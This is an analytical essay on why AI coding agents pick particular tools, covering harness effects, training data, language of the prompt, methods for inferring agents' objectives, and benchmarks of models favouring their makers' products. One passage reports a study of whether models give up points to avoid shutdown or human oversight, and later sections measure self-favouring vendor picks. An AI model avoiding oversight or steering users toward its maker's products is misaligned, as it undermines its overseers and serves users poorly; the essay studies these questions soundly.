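But the largest jump, from 13.7% to 20.5%, is between the February and June surveys. Ong and Vikati ran the February survey in version 2.1.39 of Claude Code. Amplifying gives no version for June, and the harness may well have changed in between. Two models tested in the same new harness could agree because of the harness, so their agreement doesn't show that the model generation caused the jump.

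A change in permissions could affect which tools an agent picks. In February, Claude Code sometimes stopped to ask before editing, as Sonnet 4.5 did in the caching example. An agent that stops at a plan can propose Redis without a Redis server, but one that has to run and test its work has a reason to prefer code that runs immediately. Amplifying could check this by rerunning Opus 4.6 in the newer harness, but its comparison uses only that model's February results.

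Custom builds also rose as a share of all responses, from 11.4% for Opus 4.6 to 20.1% for Fable 5. The difference in how many responses contained an identifiable pick (83% for Opus 4.6 and 94% for Fable 5) therefore can't explain the jump.

There is also some evidence that the model itself matters. The three February models ran in the same harness and already differed on caching, from no custom builds for Sonnet 4.5 to 33% for Opus 4.6. But their overall custom-build rates were within three points of each other, a difference that could be chance. The rise is also less general than Amplifying suggests. Of the six categories in its table, only caching and error monitoring had custom-build rates that rose with every model. The rate for email fell from 32% to 15% and then rose to 34%, and the rate for feature flags peaked with Opus 4.6.

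Newer Claude models probably build more themselves in some categories, and the harness probably accounts for an unknown part of the overall jump. Amplifying attributes the models' part to capability, because a stronger model can write a small cache or a set of feature flags well enough that a separate product adds little. Post-training is another possible explanation. Training a model on tasks in closed environments, where it can't open accounts or reach outside services, may teach it to avoid both. No published data separates these explanations. Blankenstein and colleagues list the effect of training on human preferences, one form of post-training, as a question for future work.

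Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 agreed on the exact tool less often, in 80% of prompts. Amplifying attributes the 15-point difference to brand preferences that the training data doesn't determine. For example, when asked for a feature-flag service, Fable 5 picked PostHog all nine times, while Opus 4.8 picked it five times and LaunchDarkly three.

Part of that difference arises because models can disagree in more ways on a question with many possible answers than on whether to build. Two models that each chose at random to build a fifth of the time would still agree on whether to build in about two-thirds of cases. Run-to-run variation probably explains some of the difference too, although Amplifying reduced that variation by comparing each model's most common pick.

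### Did newer training data replace Prisma with Drizzle?

The largest change between models in the February survey was in which library they picked for querying databases. In the Next.js project, Sonnet 4.5 picked Prisma in 79% of cases (about 11 of 14), Opus 4.5 in 40% (about 6 of 15) and Opus 4.6 in none (of about 15). In all the other cases, the models picked Drizzle, a newer library. The samples are small, but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance.

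Ong and Vikati call this a "recency gradient", meaning that newer models learn from newer data and therefore pick newer tools. But the Fable 5 report gives all three models the same training cutoff, August 2025. Anthropic's documentation lists July 2025 for Sonnet 4.5 and August 2025 for the two Opus models.

One month is unlikely to explain the change, but the training cutoff is only the date of the newest training data. Anthropic also publishes a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which a model's knowledge is most extensive. For Sonnet 4.5, that date is January 2025, six months before its training cutoff. If the Opus models knew more about the first half of 2025, newer data could explain part of Prisma's fall from 79% to 40%.

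Newer training data can't so easily explain the fall from 40% to zero, because Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 have the same training cutoff. The later models don't fit this explanation well either. Opus 4.8 was trained on data up to January 2026, yet it still picked Prisma for some prompts, and Fable 5 picked Prisma once and Drizzle 13 times. If newer data steadily pushed models away from Prisma, Opus 4.8 should have picked it no more often than Opus 4.6 did.

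Ong and Vikati also state that all three models share the same base training data and that the models' differences probably come from post-training. If the models do share this data, Ong and Vikati's recency explanation fails. But they cite no specific evidence that the data is shared, and two models with the same cutoff can still learn from different mixtures of old and new material.

The other changes that Ong and Vikati present as signs of recency are weaker:

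- Inngest overtook BullMQ for background jobs in the Next.js project, but this reflects a difference of one pick for each tool.
- Celery fell from 100% to zero in the Python project. Its main replacement, BackgroundTasks, comes with the FastAPI framework the project already used.
- Redis lost ground to Next.js's built-in cache in one project and to custom builds in another.

In the last two cases, the agent replaced a separate product with something the project already had or something it wrote itself. A growing preference for fewer dependencies would explain those changes at least as well as newer data would, and would also fit the rise in custom builds. It doesn't explain the switch from Prisma to Drizzle, since Drizzle is also a separate package, although Amplifying considers it lighter.

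These shifts also count against the strongest version of the Matthew effect, in which an early lead guarantees that agents will keep picking a tool. In web development, Claude models have switched from several established tools to newer ones. Gu and colleagues, like Ong, expect agents' picks to strengthen already popular tools, though Ong acknowledges that he hasn't measured this cycle from end to end.

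### The language of the request

In one experiment from their July comparison of Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, Ong and Vikati changed only the language of the prompt and kept each agent's model, harness and projects the same. When the prompt was in Chinese, the share of picks going to vendors that mainly serve China rose from under 2% to between 20% and 31%. All connections came from American internet addresses, so nothing else about the request pointed to China.

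Frequency may again be the cause, since Chinese text presumably mentions Chinese vendors more often. The cause could also be fit, if the agent treats the language as a clue that the application will have users in China. The results favor fit, because the change was larger where the usual Western product works worse in China. Chinese vendors received 54% to 56% of picks for text messages and notifications, where Western services often fail to reach users in China, but 7% to 14% for cloud hosting, even though Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei all offer it. Frequency alone would probably have raised the hosting figure more.

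The form of the answers also suggests that the agents accounted for a second group of users. Kimi and GLM gave separate advice for users inside and outside China in nearly 60% of their Chinese answers, and Claude did so in 28%. Each did so in fewer than 5% of its English answers. Answers with separate advice name more products, so Ong and Vikati compared shares of all picks as well as shares of answers, and the increase remained large.

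The language of the question made no difference when the request was specific enough. Two questions asked for a database with particular technical features, and all three agents picked TiDB, made by the Chinese company PingCAP, every time in both languages.

Changes in an agent's top pick are harder to interpret because agents also change their picks when asked the same question twice. Claude's top pick differed in 30% of pairs across languages and in 21% of cases between identical runs. The gap was wider for Kimi and GLM, so language clearly had an effect, but much of the raw difference would have appeared without it. The pattern was different for questions about which company's language model to use, which may be due to the agents' ties to their own makers.

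### Did Kimi and GLM learn their picks from Claude?

In English, the three agents' answers were so similar that Ong and Vikati looked for signs that the Chinese models had been trained on Claude's answers, a method called distillation. A model trained this way may acquire the older model's habits along with its skills. If Kimi or GLM had acquired Claude's tool preferences this way, it should agree with Claude more than with other models.

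Kimi and Claude had the same top pick in 63% of English cases, Kimi and GLM in 62%, and GLM and Claude in 59%. When exactly two of the three agreed, the differences between pairs were no larger than chance could explain.

Agreement on popular products is weak evidence of where a model learned its preferences, so Ong and Vikati also ran a more selective test. They took 48 combinations of prompt and project from their earlier comparison of Claude Code and Codex, all cases in which each agent had a stable pick and the two picks differed. Kimi matched Claude Code in 22 cases, Codex in 18 and neither in 8. In the 46 cases they could score for GLM, it matched Claude Code in 11, Codex in 14 and neither in 21. Neither model's split between Claude Code and Codex differs detectably from an even one.

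The test could easily have missed a real influence. Only 40 of Kimi's choices matched either Claude's pick or Codex's, and at least 27 of those would have had to match Claude's to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. The Claude and Codex picks were also four months old, and each Chinese model answered only once. Ong and Vikati acknowledge these limits and say the test can't identify what either model trained on.

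The even split is also a doubtful baseline. If Claude's picks on these 48 questions were more common than Codex's, a model with no connection to either company might match Claude more often. Running a few such models on the same questions would show what split to expect. In the BiasBusters experiments, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba tended to favor the same services, so a shared preference is weak evidence that one model learned from another.

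## When is a choice evidence of an objective?

Even if researchers knew where an agent's disposition came from, they would still have to ask whether the agent is pursuing a goal. An agent that picks Redis for every caching job might be trying to give the user a fast application, trying to sell Redis, or just producing its usual answer. Economists and computer scientists have inferred goals from choices for decades, and their work shows how much an observer has to assume to do so.

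### Working backwards from choices

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed inferring what consumers prefer from what they buy. If a shopper buys apples when she could have afforded pears, she reveals a preference for apples. To be consistent, she shouldn't buy pears on another day when she could afford the apples. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts Sydney Afriat's 1967 proof that a finite record of purchases fits some utility function (a score that is higher for preferred outcomes) exactly when it passes a stricter consistency test.

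A shopper who passes the consistency test of revealed preference theory behaves as if she were maximizing a score, but this doesn't show that she has a goal. An agent that always picks Redis would pass easily, whether or not it had a goal. The theory also assumes that the buyer has an explicit budget, whereas studies of language models have to use the prompt as a substitute. According to the survey, these studies' results vary with the prompt, the model and its version.

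Computer scientists have their own approach, inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a program learns a policy, or rule for acting, that scores well. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell reversed this by starting with a policy and looking for a reward function under which it would score higher than the alternatives.

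Later methods allow for mistakes. They often assume that the probability of choosing option *a* is proportional to exp(β × U(*a*)), where U is the option's value to the agent and β is how reliably the agent chooses the better option. Suppose an agent picks Redis in 90% of runs and Memcached in the other 10%. Then β × (U(Redis) − U(Memcached)) = ln 9, or about 2.2. The picks determine only this product, so they can't distinguish a strong preference followed unreliably from a weak one followed reliably. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates models' preferences from economic choice tasks using a rule of this kind, plus an allowance for occasional random lapses.

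### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

The problem becomes much worse when the observer doesn't know what kind of mistakes the agent makes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a reward function R paired with a "planner" p, the decision rule that turns R into a policy. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward. So even someone who knew what the agent would do in every possible situation couldn't deduce its goal from that alone.

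Armstrong and Mindermann give three absurd pairs that fit any behavior at all:

- The agent has no goal, and its planner produces the observed actions regardless.
- The agent's goal is to perform exactly the actions it performs, and it always takes the highest-scoring action.
- The agent has the opposite goal, and it always takes the lowest-scoring action.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out these absurd pairs of goal and planner, because they are very simple. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Every pair that fits the policy must contain enough information to compute it, so no pair's program can be much shorter than the policy's own shortest program. The absurd pairs add only a few lines to that program, while a believable account of a person also has to specify her biases and how strong they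 are. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity can't distinguish someone who wants money from someone who hates money and gets every decision wrong.

The claim that believable accounts are longer is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples of human bias, and program length depends on the programming language. But the basic result, that behavior fits any goal given the right planner, doesn't depend on that claim or on program length. Observers therefore need what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. For a coding agent, a modest one would be that it takes steps that, given what it has read, tend to achieve its objective. This rules out the explanation that an agent that always installs Redis wants to avoid it and installs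 it by mistake each time.

### The agent that always picks Redis

Redis is a separate program that several running copies of an application, called processes, can share as a cache. Developers can run it themselves for free, and the company behind it sells a hosted version. Suppose an agent has picked Redis every time it was asked to add caching so far. Every project ran as several processes on a machine where Redis was available, and no project had an account for the hosted version.

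Now give the agent a project that will only ever run as one process, so a small cache in the application's own memory would do. Redis is still available on the machine, and this time the project also has an account for paid Redis hosting. Three explanations that agreed until now make different predictions:

| Goal | Decision rule | Pick so far | Pick in the new project |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Answer caching requests with Redis | Redis | Redis, run on the machine |
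| A working cache with little upkeep | Take the option that best serves the goal | Redis | A cache in the application's memory |
| Revenue for the company behind Redis | Take the option that best serves the goal | Redis | Paid Redis hosting |

Suppose the agent writes the small in-memory cache. The second explanation predicted this, but a more complicated habit, such as using Redis for several processes and memory for one, could also explain it. An agent could have learned that rule from programming guides. Fable 5's answer to Amplifying's caching request also fits the rule.

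Someone can always write a longer rule to fit known results. Researchers can guard against this by recording their predictions before the test and choosing situations that programming guides are unlikely to cover. If the goal of "a working cache with little upkeep" keeps predicting unfamiliar cases correctly, while the habit needs a new clause each time, the goal is the better predictor of the next case. Armstrong and Mindermann's result doesn't undermine this reasoning, because they assume an observer who already knows the whole policy and has nothing left to predict.

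A surprising choice can also come from a false belief. An agent that wants to save the user trouble might still install Redis if it misread the project and thought it ran several processes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives limits on how well an observer can predict an agent in new environments from its past behavior, even if an internal model of the world guides the agent. Researchers should check what the agent believed about the project before interpreting a surprising choice as a sign of a different goal.

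### Four tests

Because an agent with an objective changes its means when circumstances change, researchers can test for one by changing the consequences of a pick, attaching a price to it, blocking it, or looking for the same aim in unrelated tasks. These are the results to expect if the agent always picks Redis for the reason on the left:

| Reason for the picks | Redis stops helping the user | Redis has a price | Redis is blocked | Unrelated tasks |
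|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit from training | Still Redis | Still Redis, whoever benefits | Retries, or uses the next most familiar cache | A separate favorite in each category |
| Harness instruction | Redis until someone removes the instruction | Redis until someone removes the instruction | Whatever the instruction allows | A pattern only where the instruction applies |
| Surroundings | Redis while the project is set up for it | Whatever is easiest to install | Whatever else is available | Picks that follow each project's contents |
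| Objective: help the user | Switches | Pays only if the user gains enough | Any cache that works | Different products, each suited to its task |
| Objective: sell Redis | Still Redis | Pays if the company gains | Another route to the company's products | The company's products wherever it has one |

The harness and the surroundings are the easiest to check, because researchers can replace the system prompt or clear the project folder and see whether the picks change. "Fit to the task" has no row of its own because an agent can pick a suitable tool either from a well-learned habit or because it aims to help. "Habit from training" covers both how often a tool appears in training data and the effects of post-training, since these tests can't separate them.

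### Changing the consequences

Psychologists developed this test, called outcome devaluation, in the 1980s to find out whether a rat's learned behavior was goal-directed or habitual. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then make the food unappealing, often by pairing it with an injection that makes the rat ill, as *Place vs. Response Learning* explains. If the rat later stops pressing the lever, it had been pressing to get the food, and if it continues, it had been pressing out of habit.

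The experimenters give no food during the final test, so the rat can't learn anything new from the results of its actions. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* used a gentler version, letting mice first drink their fill of the flavor they had been working for. Mice with limited training then pressed the lever less than they did after filling up on a different flavor.

For the Redis agent, researchers could add a note to the project that the host charges the user a monthly fee for each separate server. The request would still be "add caching," and nothing would tell the agent to avoid Redis. Some runs should instead get a nearly identical note that the host abolished the fee last year. If the agent drops Redis in both cases, it is probably reacting to an unfavorable mention of servers rather than to the cost.

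An agent trying to sell Redis would ignore a fee charged to the user, and so would an agent that chooses Redis out of habit. To tell them apart, researchers also need to devalue the sale, for example by making clear to the agent that the company will earn nothing from this project. They could also train copies of one model to hold opposite beliefs about which outcome earns reward and compare the copies' choices.

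*The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a related experiment in which an animal gets its reward whether or not it presses the lever. Goal-directed animals then press less. The equivalent for a coding agent would be to run it on a hosting platform that already caches everything, where an agent that wanted the application to have a cache would have no reason to install Redis.

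*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) warns that experimenters mistake goal-directed actions for habits when they don't reduce an outcome's value enough. A test of a coding agent might go wrong in a similar way if the agent never opens the note about the fee, or if the fee is too small to matter. Researchers should check the transcript to see whether the agent read the note.

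Repetition alone doesn't show that a choice is a habit. According to *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, many studies found that actions stayed goal-directed even after extensive training. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five experiments that failed to produce habits in people through repetition. An agent that picks Redis a thousand times in a row could still be choosing it to serve a goal.

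### Attaching a price

People often show that they want something by giving up something else for it. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) applies this idea to language models with a game. The model chooses 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points, but choosing 3 also brings a period of shutdown or human oversight. The prompt gives the length of that period on a scale from 0 to 10. If a model switches from 3 to 2 as the rating rises, it is giving up a point to avoid the shutdown or oversight.

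The Redis agent might have to complete ten extra installation steps to use Redis, or accept a slower result on a test it has to pass. But an agent with a fixed habit might do the same because it never considers anything else. Researchers should therefore keep these drawbacks the same and change who benefits from the choice. An agent trying to help the user would accept the extra steps when Redis made the application faster and refuse them when it didn't.

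In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they had said they preferred. They asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving people from different countries, and built a ranking for each model. The rankings correctly predicted 94% of further choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model won.

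If the models cared about these outcomes, they should have written better when the prize was one they ranked highly. But judges who didn't know the prize preferred that version only 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the prompt stressed the importance of doing well, the judges preferred the result 77% of the time, so the models could write better and the judges could tell. The models also wrote worse when the prize was harmful, so they didn't ignore the prizes altogether.

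This is good evidence that a model can rank options consistently without the ranking motivating it. It doesn't rule out objectives in general, because Zhou and Ackerman tested only writing quality and didn't include the most capable models. A coding agent might choose a vendor whenever it had the chance, even if it didn't put more effort into its code for that vendor's sake.

### Blocking the usual route

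*Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026), a study of simulated creatures, lists persistence and equifinality (reaching the same end by different routes) among the classical criteria for goal-directedness. Researchers can check a coding agent for both by blocking installation of the Redis package and recording what the agent does next.

When an agent's first attempt fails, what its later attempts have in common is better evidence of an objective than the fact that it kept trying, because training for coding tasks probably rewards agents for recovering from errors. If an agent can't download Redis, tries Memcached and then writes its own cache, all its attempts are ways to get a cache. If it instead tries another download site and then the company's hosted Redis service, they are all ways to get Redis, though an agent stuck on a familiar name might do the same. Researchers could test for that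 by offering another product from the same company under an unfamiliar name.

Ong's comparison included an accidental version of this test, the Codex session that ended in a custom build because the network was blocked. The result is consistent with an agent trying to finish the user's task, but one session is weak evidence.

### Looking across unrelated tasks

An agent trying to sell one company's products should favor them for databases, message queues and search as well as caching. An agent trying to save the user work would pick many different products, but they should share certain features, such as needing no new account. If each pick is a separate habit, the picks should have no beneficiary or feature in common.

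An agent can seem to have an objective of favoring one vendor when it is only choosing products that appear often in its training data, since a large company may have the best-known product in many categories. Testing a control model with no tie to the company shows how often a model would choose the company's products anyway. Claims that agents favor their own makers' products depend on this comparison.

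A pattern in two or three categories may also not hold in others. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked models to answer a cultural survey as people from 65 countries would, then grouped the countries by their scores on six cultural dimensions. Groupings based on only one or two dimensions matched the full grouping little better than chance. The same was true of real people's answers.

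### Do language models have stable preferences?

All four tests assume that an agent has a steady disposition. Researchers disagree about whether language models do, and most of the evidence comes from asking models to choose between two written options.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, make the best-known case that models have stable preferences. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and required the answer "A" or "B." They showed each pair in both orders. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, allowing it to vary randomly around an average. If outcomes x and y have average utilities μx and μy and variances σx² and σy², the model should choose x over y with probability Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

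The formula fitted larger models better. Larger models also made fewer circular choices, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. The largest models did this in fewer than 1% of triples. When Mazeika and colleagues asked questions without listing options, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models gave their highest-utility answer more than 60% of the time.

In one set of comparisons, GPT-4o seemed to value lives differently by country, trading roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues repeated the country comparisons using rating scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, GPT-4o again favored some countries, but on a five-point scale it chose "No preference" for every pair.

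Khan and colleagues conclude that the format largely creates the preferences. However, Mazeika and colleagues had already acknowledged that the model might answer that it favors no country if asked outright, and post-training could well have trained it to do so. If so, a forced choice may reveal a real tendency that doesn't show in the model's usual answer. I think the two results are compatible, because GPT-4o leans towards some countries when it has to choose, but so weakly that the preference disappears when a neutral option is available.

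Coding agents usually have to choose something, so they are closer to a forced choice. Their neutral option is to ask the user. If an agent picked Redis whenever it had to choose, but asked a question whenever the prompt invited one, a table of its picks would overstate its preference for Redis.

Other studies suggest that stability depends on the question. In *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), eight models repeated their choices between films 96% to 100% of the time with randomness set to zero. The four larger models also ranked the films similarly when the wording changed. But *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) found that several model families often changed their choice between a short-term and a long-term option when the order of the options was reversed. It argues that a model that does this "is not expressing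 a preference." *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) cites earlier questionnaire studies that found similar shifts when researchers changed the language, question order or answer format.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real choices by making 20 models start the task they chose. In one experiment, the models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same job. At the same output length, they usually chose the shorter version more often for tedious jobs, such as alphabetizing words, than for creative ones, such as writing metaphors. The difference was larger for more capable models.

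More capable models also made fewer circular choices between questions to answer. But on workplace tasks, that trend largely disappeared once Wang and colleagues excluded models that strongly favored either the first or the second option listed. They define preferences as stable dispositions to choose one thing over another, and their results support the claim that models have preferences in this sense. The results don't show that a model would change its approach in order to avoid alphabetizing, as it would if avoiding tedium were an objective.

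### Measuring goal-directedness in an agent

*Math for AI safety* (2026) treats defining an AI system's goal precisely as an open problem for mathematicians. But researchers can test whether an agent pursues a goal they have given it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model that had to navigate a grid to a target square.

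In one version of Arghal and colleagues' task, a model had to collect a key to get through a locked door that blocked its way. It succeeded in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, the key had no use, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67% of the time. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

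The same model could therefore pursue a goal competently and still show something like a habit. A coding agent could likewise install Redis to serve the user in one project and out of familiarity in the next. Asking whether the agent has an objective may be too coarse, and it is safer to ask what explains a particular kind of choice.

Arghal and colleagues also trained a second program to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its internal activity. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one, which suggests that many errors came from a mistaken picture rather than a different goal. This figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, because there are only four possible moves and some would be right on almost any map. Altering the activity in a single layer didn't change the model's moves, so it isn't clear that the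 model used the reconstructed picture.

An agent that lacks an ability can also look as if it lacks a goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore evaluates whether models use the abilities they have. Similarly, researchers should check that an agent can work out the user's costs before concluding that it doesn't care about them.

### How much can a count of picks show?

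Counting how often an agent picks each tool is enough to predict its next pick in a similar project, which may be all a vendor or developer needs. The count is much weaker evidence of the agent's objectives, and a larger sample doesn't necessarily make it stronger.

Bayes' rule compares two explanations by multiplying the odds between them by the ratio of the probabilities that each gives to the observed pick. In an ordinary project, a habit of choosing Redis and the objective of helping the user might both predict Redis with 95% probability. The ratio is then 1, so no number of Redis picks in such projects would change the odds.

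In the single-process project, the probability of choosing Redis might be 95% if the agent is following the habit and only 10% if it is pursuing the objective. One Redis pick then multiplies the odds in favor of habit by 9.5. A second pick, in a different project with the same probabilities, raises the combined factor to about 90. Repeating the same project adds less evidence, because one misleading phrase in the prompt could cause every Redis pick.

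Counts from existing surveys are more informative when researchers split them by project. For example, Claude Code's email picks differed between the Next.js and Python projects, which rules out a habit of always picking Resend, but the agent could still have a separate habit for each framework.

Counts can also be evidence against an objective. Claude Code's hosting picks switched from Vercel to mostly Railway in the Python project. An agent trying to promote Vercel would probably have picked it more often there. But an agent that favored Vercel only where the choice was easy to defend could have produced the same pattern.

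## Do agents favour their makers' products?

An agent is self-favoring if it picks products from its own maker, or its maker's partners, more often than unaffiliated models do on the same task. The definition covers any cause, so an agent could be self-favoring out of habit. Some picks have an obvious benefit for the agent's maker, because the maker sells other products too. Google sells cloud storage as well as Gemini, Amazon sells speech recognition as well as its Nova models, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each bought a company that makes developer tools. Claude Code tends to pick Vercel for web projects, which brings Anthropic no obvious benefit because Anthropic doesn't own Vercel.

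### A benchmark with control models

In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Melih Catal and colleagues at the universities of Zurich and Mannheim built VIBench, a benchmark of 20 Python programming tasks that each need an outside service, such as storing files, transcribing speech or passing messages between programs. Amazon, Google, Alibaba and the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership each have a suitable service for every task, and IBM has one for 16 of them.

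Ten of the models came from companies that sell these services, two each from Google, OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Alibaba. Catal and colleagues counted Microsoft's services as OpenAI's because the two companies are partners. Three control models came from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, which have no known tie to any of the five vendors. The study included no Anthropic models, so the results don't cover Claude. A Claude model would be hard to classify because both Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic.

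Each task has four subtasks. In the direct test, all 13 models wrote code for every subtask from a single prompt, with no harness. The prompt was either a plain request, a half-written file with gaps, or a request followed by a list of suitable services. Each model made five attempts at each prompt, for a total of 15,600 answers. In the agentic test, ten of the models worked inside OpenCode, an open-source harness, and built a ten-file project for each task, for a total of 2,000 runs. Every VIBench prompt required an outside service, so unlike in Amplifying's surveys, the models could not choose a custom build.

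A program then searched the code for each vendor's libraries and web addresses. If a file used two vendors, each got half a pick. Two of the researchers labeled 400 outputs by hand, and the program's final version agreed with their labels on 398 of them. But they had refined the program on those same outputs, so it may do slightly worse on new code.

### How the score works

For each task, Catal and colleagues take the share of a model's picks that go to its own maker and subtract the average share that the three control models give to that maker:

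score on a task = model's share for its maker − controls' average share for that maker

The final score is the average over all the tasks, with more weight on tasks that have more outputs. In the direct test, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave Google 47.0% of its picks. DeepSeek's model gave Google 32.0%, Mistral's 33.7% and xAI's 18.9%, an average of 28.2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash therefore scored +18.8 percentage points (47.0 − 28.2).

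The rate among unaffiliated models makes up more than half of that 47%. The score also depends on the choice of controls. It would be +13.3 with Mistral's model as the only control, and +28.1 with xAI's.

These are the scores for all ten affiliated models, in percentage points:

| Model | Maker | Direct test | Agentic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | +18.8 | +39.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | −4.5 | +16.3 |
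| Nova Pro | Amazon | +12.2 | +30.8 |
| Nova-2 Lite | Amazon | −13.8 | Not tested |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | OpenAI | +7.9 | +18.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | +0.5 | +6.9 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | Alibaba | +3.1 | Not tested |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Alibaba | 0.0 | +3.3 |
| Granite 4.0 H Small | IBM | +2.9 | +2.4 |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | IBM | +2.6 | Not tested |

In the direct test, six of the ten models favored their makers more than chance would explain, including at least one model from each company. Some of these effects are tiny in practice. IBM's Granite 4.0 H Small gave IBM 3.2% of its picks, compared with 0.2% for the controls, but it gave Google 41.7%.

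Amazon's two models showed opposite preferences. Nova-2 Lite picked Amazon only 11.8% of the time and Google 44.7%. Amazon probably wouldn't have released a model that favours Google's cloud services if it had trained its models to promote its own, so differences in training data seem a more likely explanation for both results.

Catal and colleagues also measured how concentrated each model's picks were, regardless of vendor. Concentration had almost no correlation with self-favoring, so a model can have very strong favorites without favoring its maker.

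### Why the scores rise in agents

Six of the seven affiliated models in the agentic test scored higher there than in the direct test. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave Google 71.4% of its picks, while the controls gave Google 32.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from a negative score to a clearly positive one. Its negative score depends on the choice of controls, because it would have been +4.8 with xAI's model as the only control, but its agentic score is positive against every combination of controls.

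A model's score can rise even if it doesn't pick its maker's products more often. GPT-5.4 gave Microsoft and OpenAI 27.7% of its picks in the direct test and 26.8% in the agentic test. Its score rose because the share that the controls gave those two companies fell from 27.2% to 19.9%. The same fall accounts for about seven of the ten points that GPT-5.4 Mini gained. For the two Gemini models and Nova Pro, most or all of the increase came from the models picking their makers' products more often.

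The list of suitable services also had different effects in the two tests. On direct prompts, it lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from about +30 to −3.5, which is indistinguishable from zero. As an agent, Gemini scored +39 with or without the list. The list raised Nova Pro's score on direct prompts from +4.9 to +16.8 but lowered its score as an agent from +51.0 to +10.6. Naming the alternatives in a prompt therefore doesn't reliably produce an even-handed choice.

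In the agentic test, unlike the direct one, the models were also told from the start that they had ten files to write. To test whether this alone raised the makers' shares of picks, Catal and colleagues had three models write all ten files in a single response, without a harness. In the four files that matched the direct subtasks, Google's share of Gemini 2.5 Flash's picks was 43.2%, compared with 79.0% when the model worked as an agent. Amazon's share of Nova Pro's picks was 23.3%, compared with 70.0% as an agent. GPT-5.4 Mini's result changed little, from 37.9% in a single response to 43.5% as an agent.

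Something about working in the agent loop therefore matters a great deal for two of the three models. Seeing earlier files while writing the next one probably isn't the whole explanation, because a model that writes ten files in one response sees them too. OpenCode's own text doesn't seem to be responsible for Gemini 2.5 Flash's score either, since the score was nearly the same (+37.2) in a second harness, OpenAI's Agents SDK. But Nova Pro's score on plain requests fell by about half in that harness, from +51.0 to +26.2, so a self-favoring score describes the combination of model and harness.

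### Favoring that spreads to unrelated files

Each agentic project also included four files for other jobs. In the logging project, for instance, the agent first wrote code to record and search an application's logs, then had to write separate files to summarize incidents, translate messages, check text for unsafe content and prepare log entries for search. A project that keeps its logs with Amazon can use any company's translation service.

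Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google in the first file in 149 of 197 runs, and in those runs it also gave Google 90.3% of its picks in the four unrelated files. Some of this may be convenience, because staying with one vendor means one account and one bill. As a baseline for that effect, the controls gave Google 45.2% of their later picks on tasks where they had also started with it, compared with 91.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same tasks. GPT-5.4 Mini and Nova Pro also stayed with their makers much more than the controls did. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Google 48.9% of its later picks, close to the controls' 46.5%.

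Catal and colleagues then gave three of the models a first file that already used Google, Amazon or Microsoft. In the unrelated files, the models stayed with that vendor in 78.2% of picks when it was their own maker and in 50.3% when it was a competitor. When they switched vendors, they chose their own maker about three-quarters of the time, but that share is hard to judge without the same figure for the controls.

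The models favored their makers' services mainly when no service had been chosen yet. In files that continued the same job, they kept a competitor's service in 82.8% of picks, almost as often as they kept their own maker's (88.6%).

### Statsig and Bun

VIBench tests large cloud vendors. Ong's comparison of Claude Code and Codex included two smaller products because the agents' makers had recently bought them. OpenAI announced on September 2, 2025 that it was buying Statsig, which sells feature flags and tools for testing new features on some users. Anthropic announced on December 2, 2025 that it was buying Bun, a free program that runs JavaScript outside the browser and competes with Node.js.

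| Product and owner | Agent | Mentioned | Picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statsig (OpenAI) | Codex | 31 of 75 | 20 of 75 |
| Statsig (OpenAI) | Claude Code | 21 of 75 | 0 of 75 |
| Bun (Anthropic) | Claude Code | 29 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Bun (Anthropic) | Codex | 22 of 30 | 4 of 30 |

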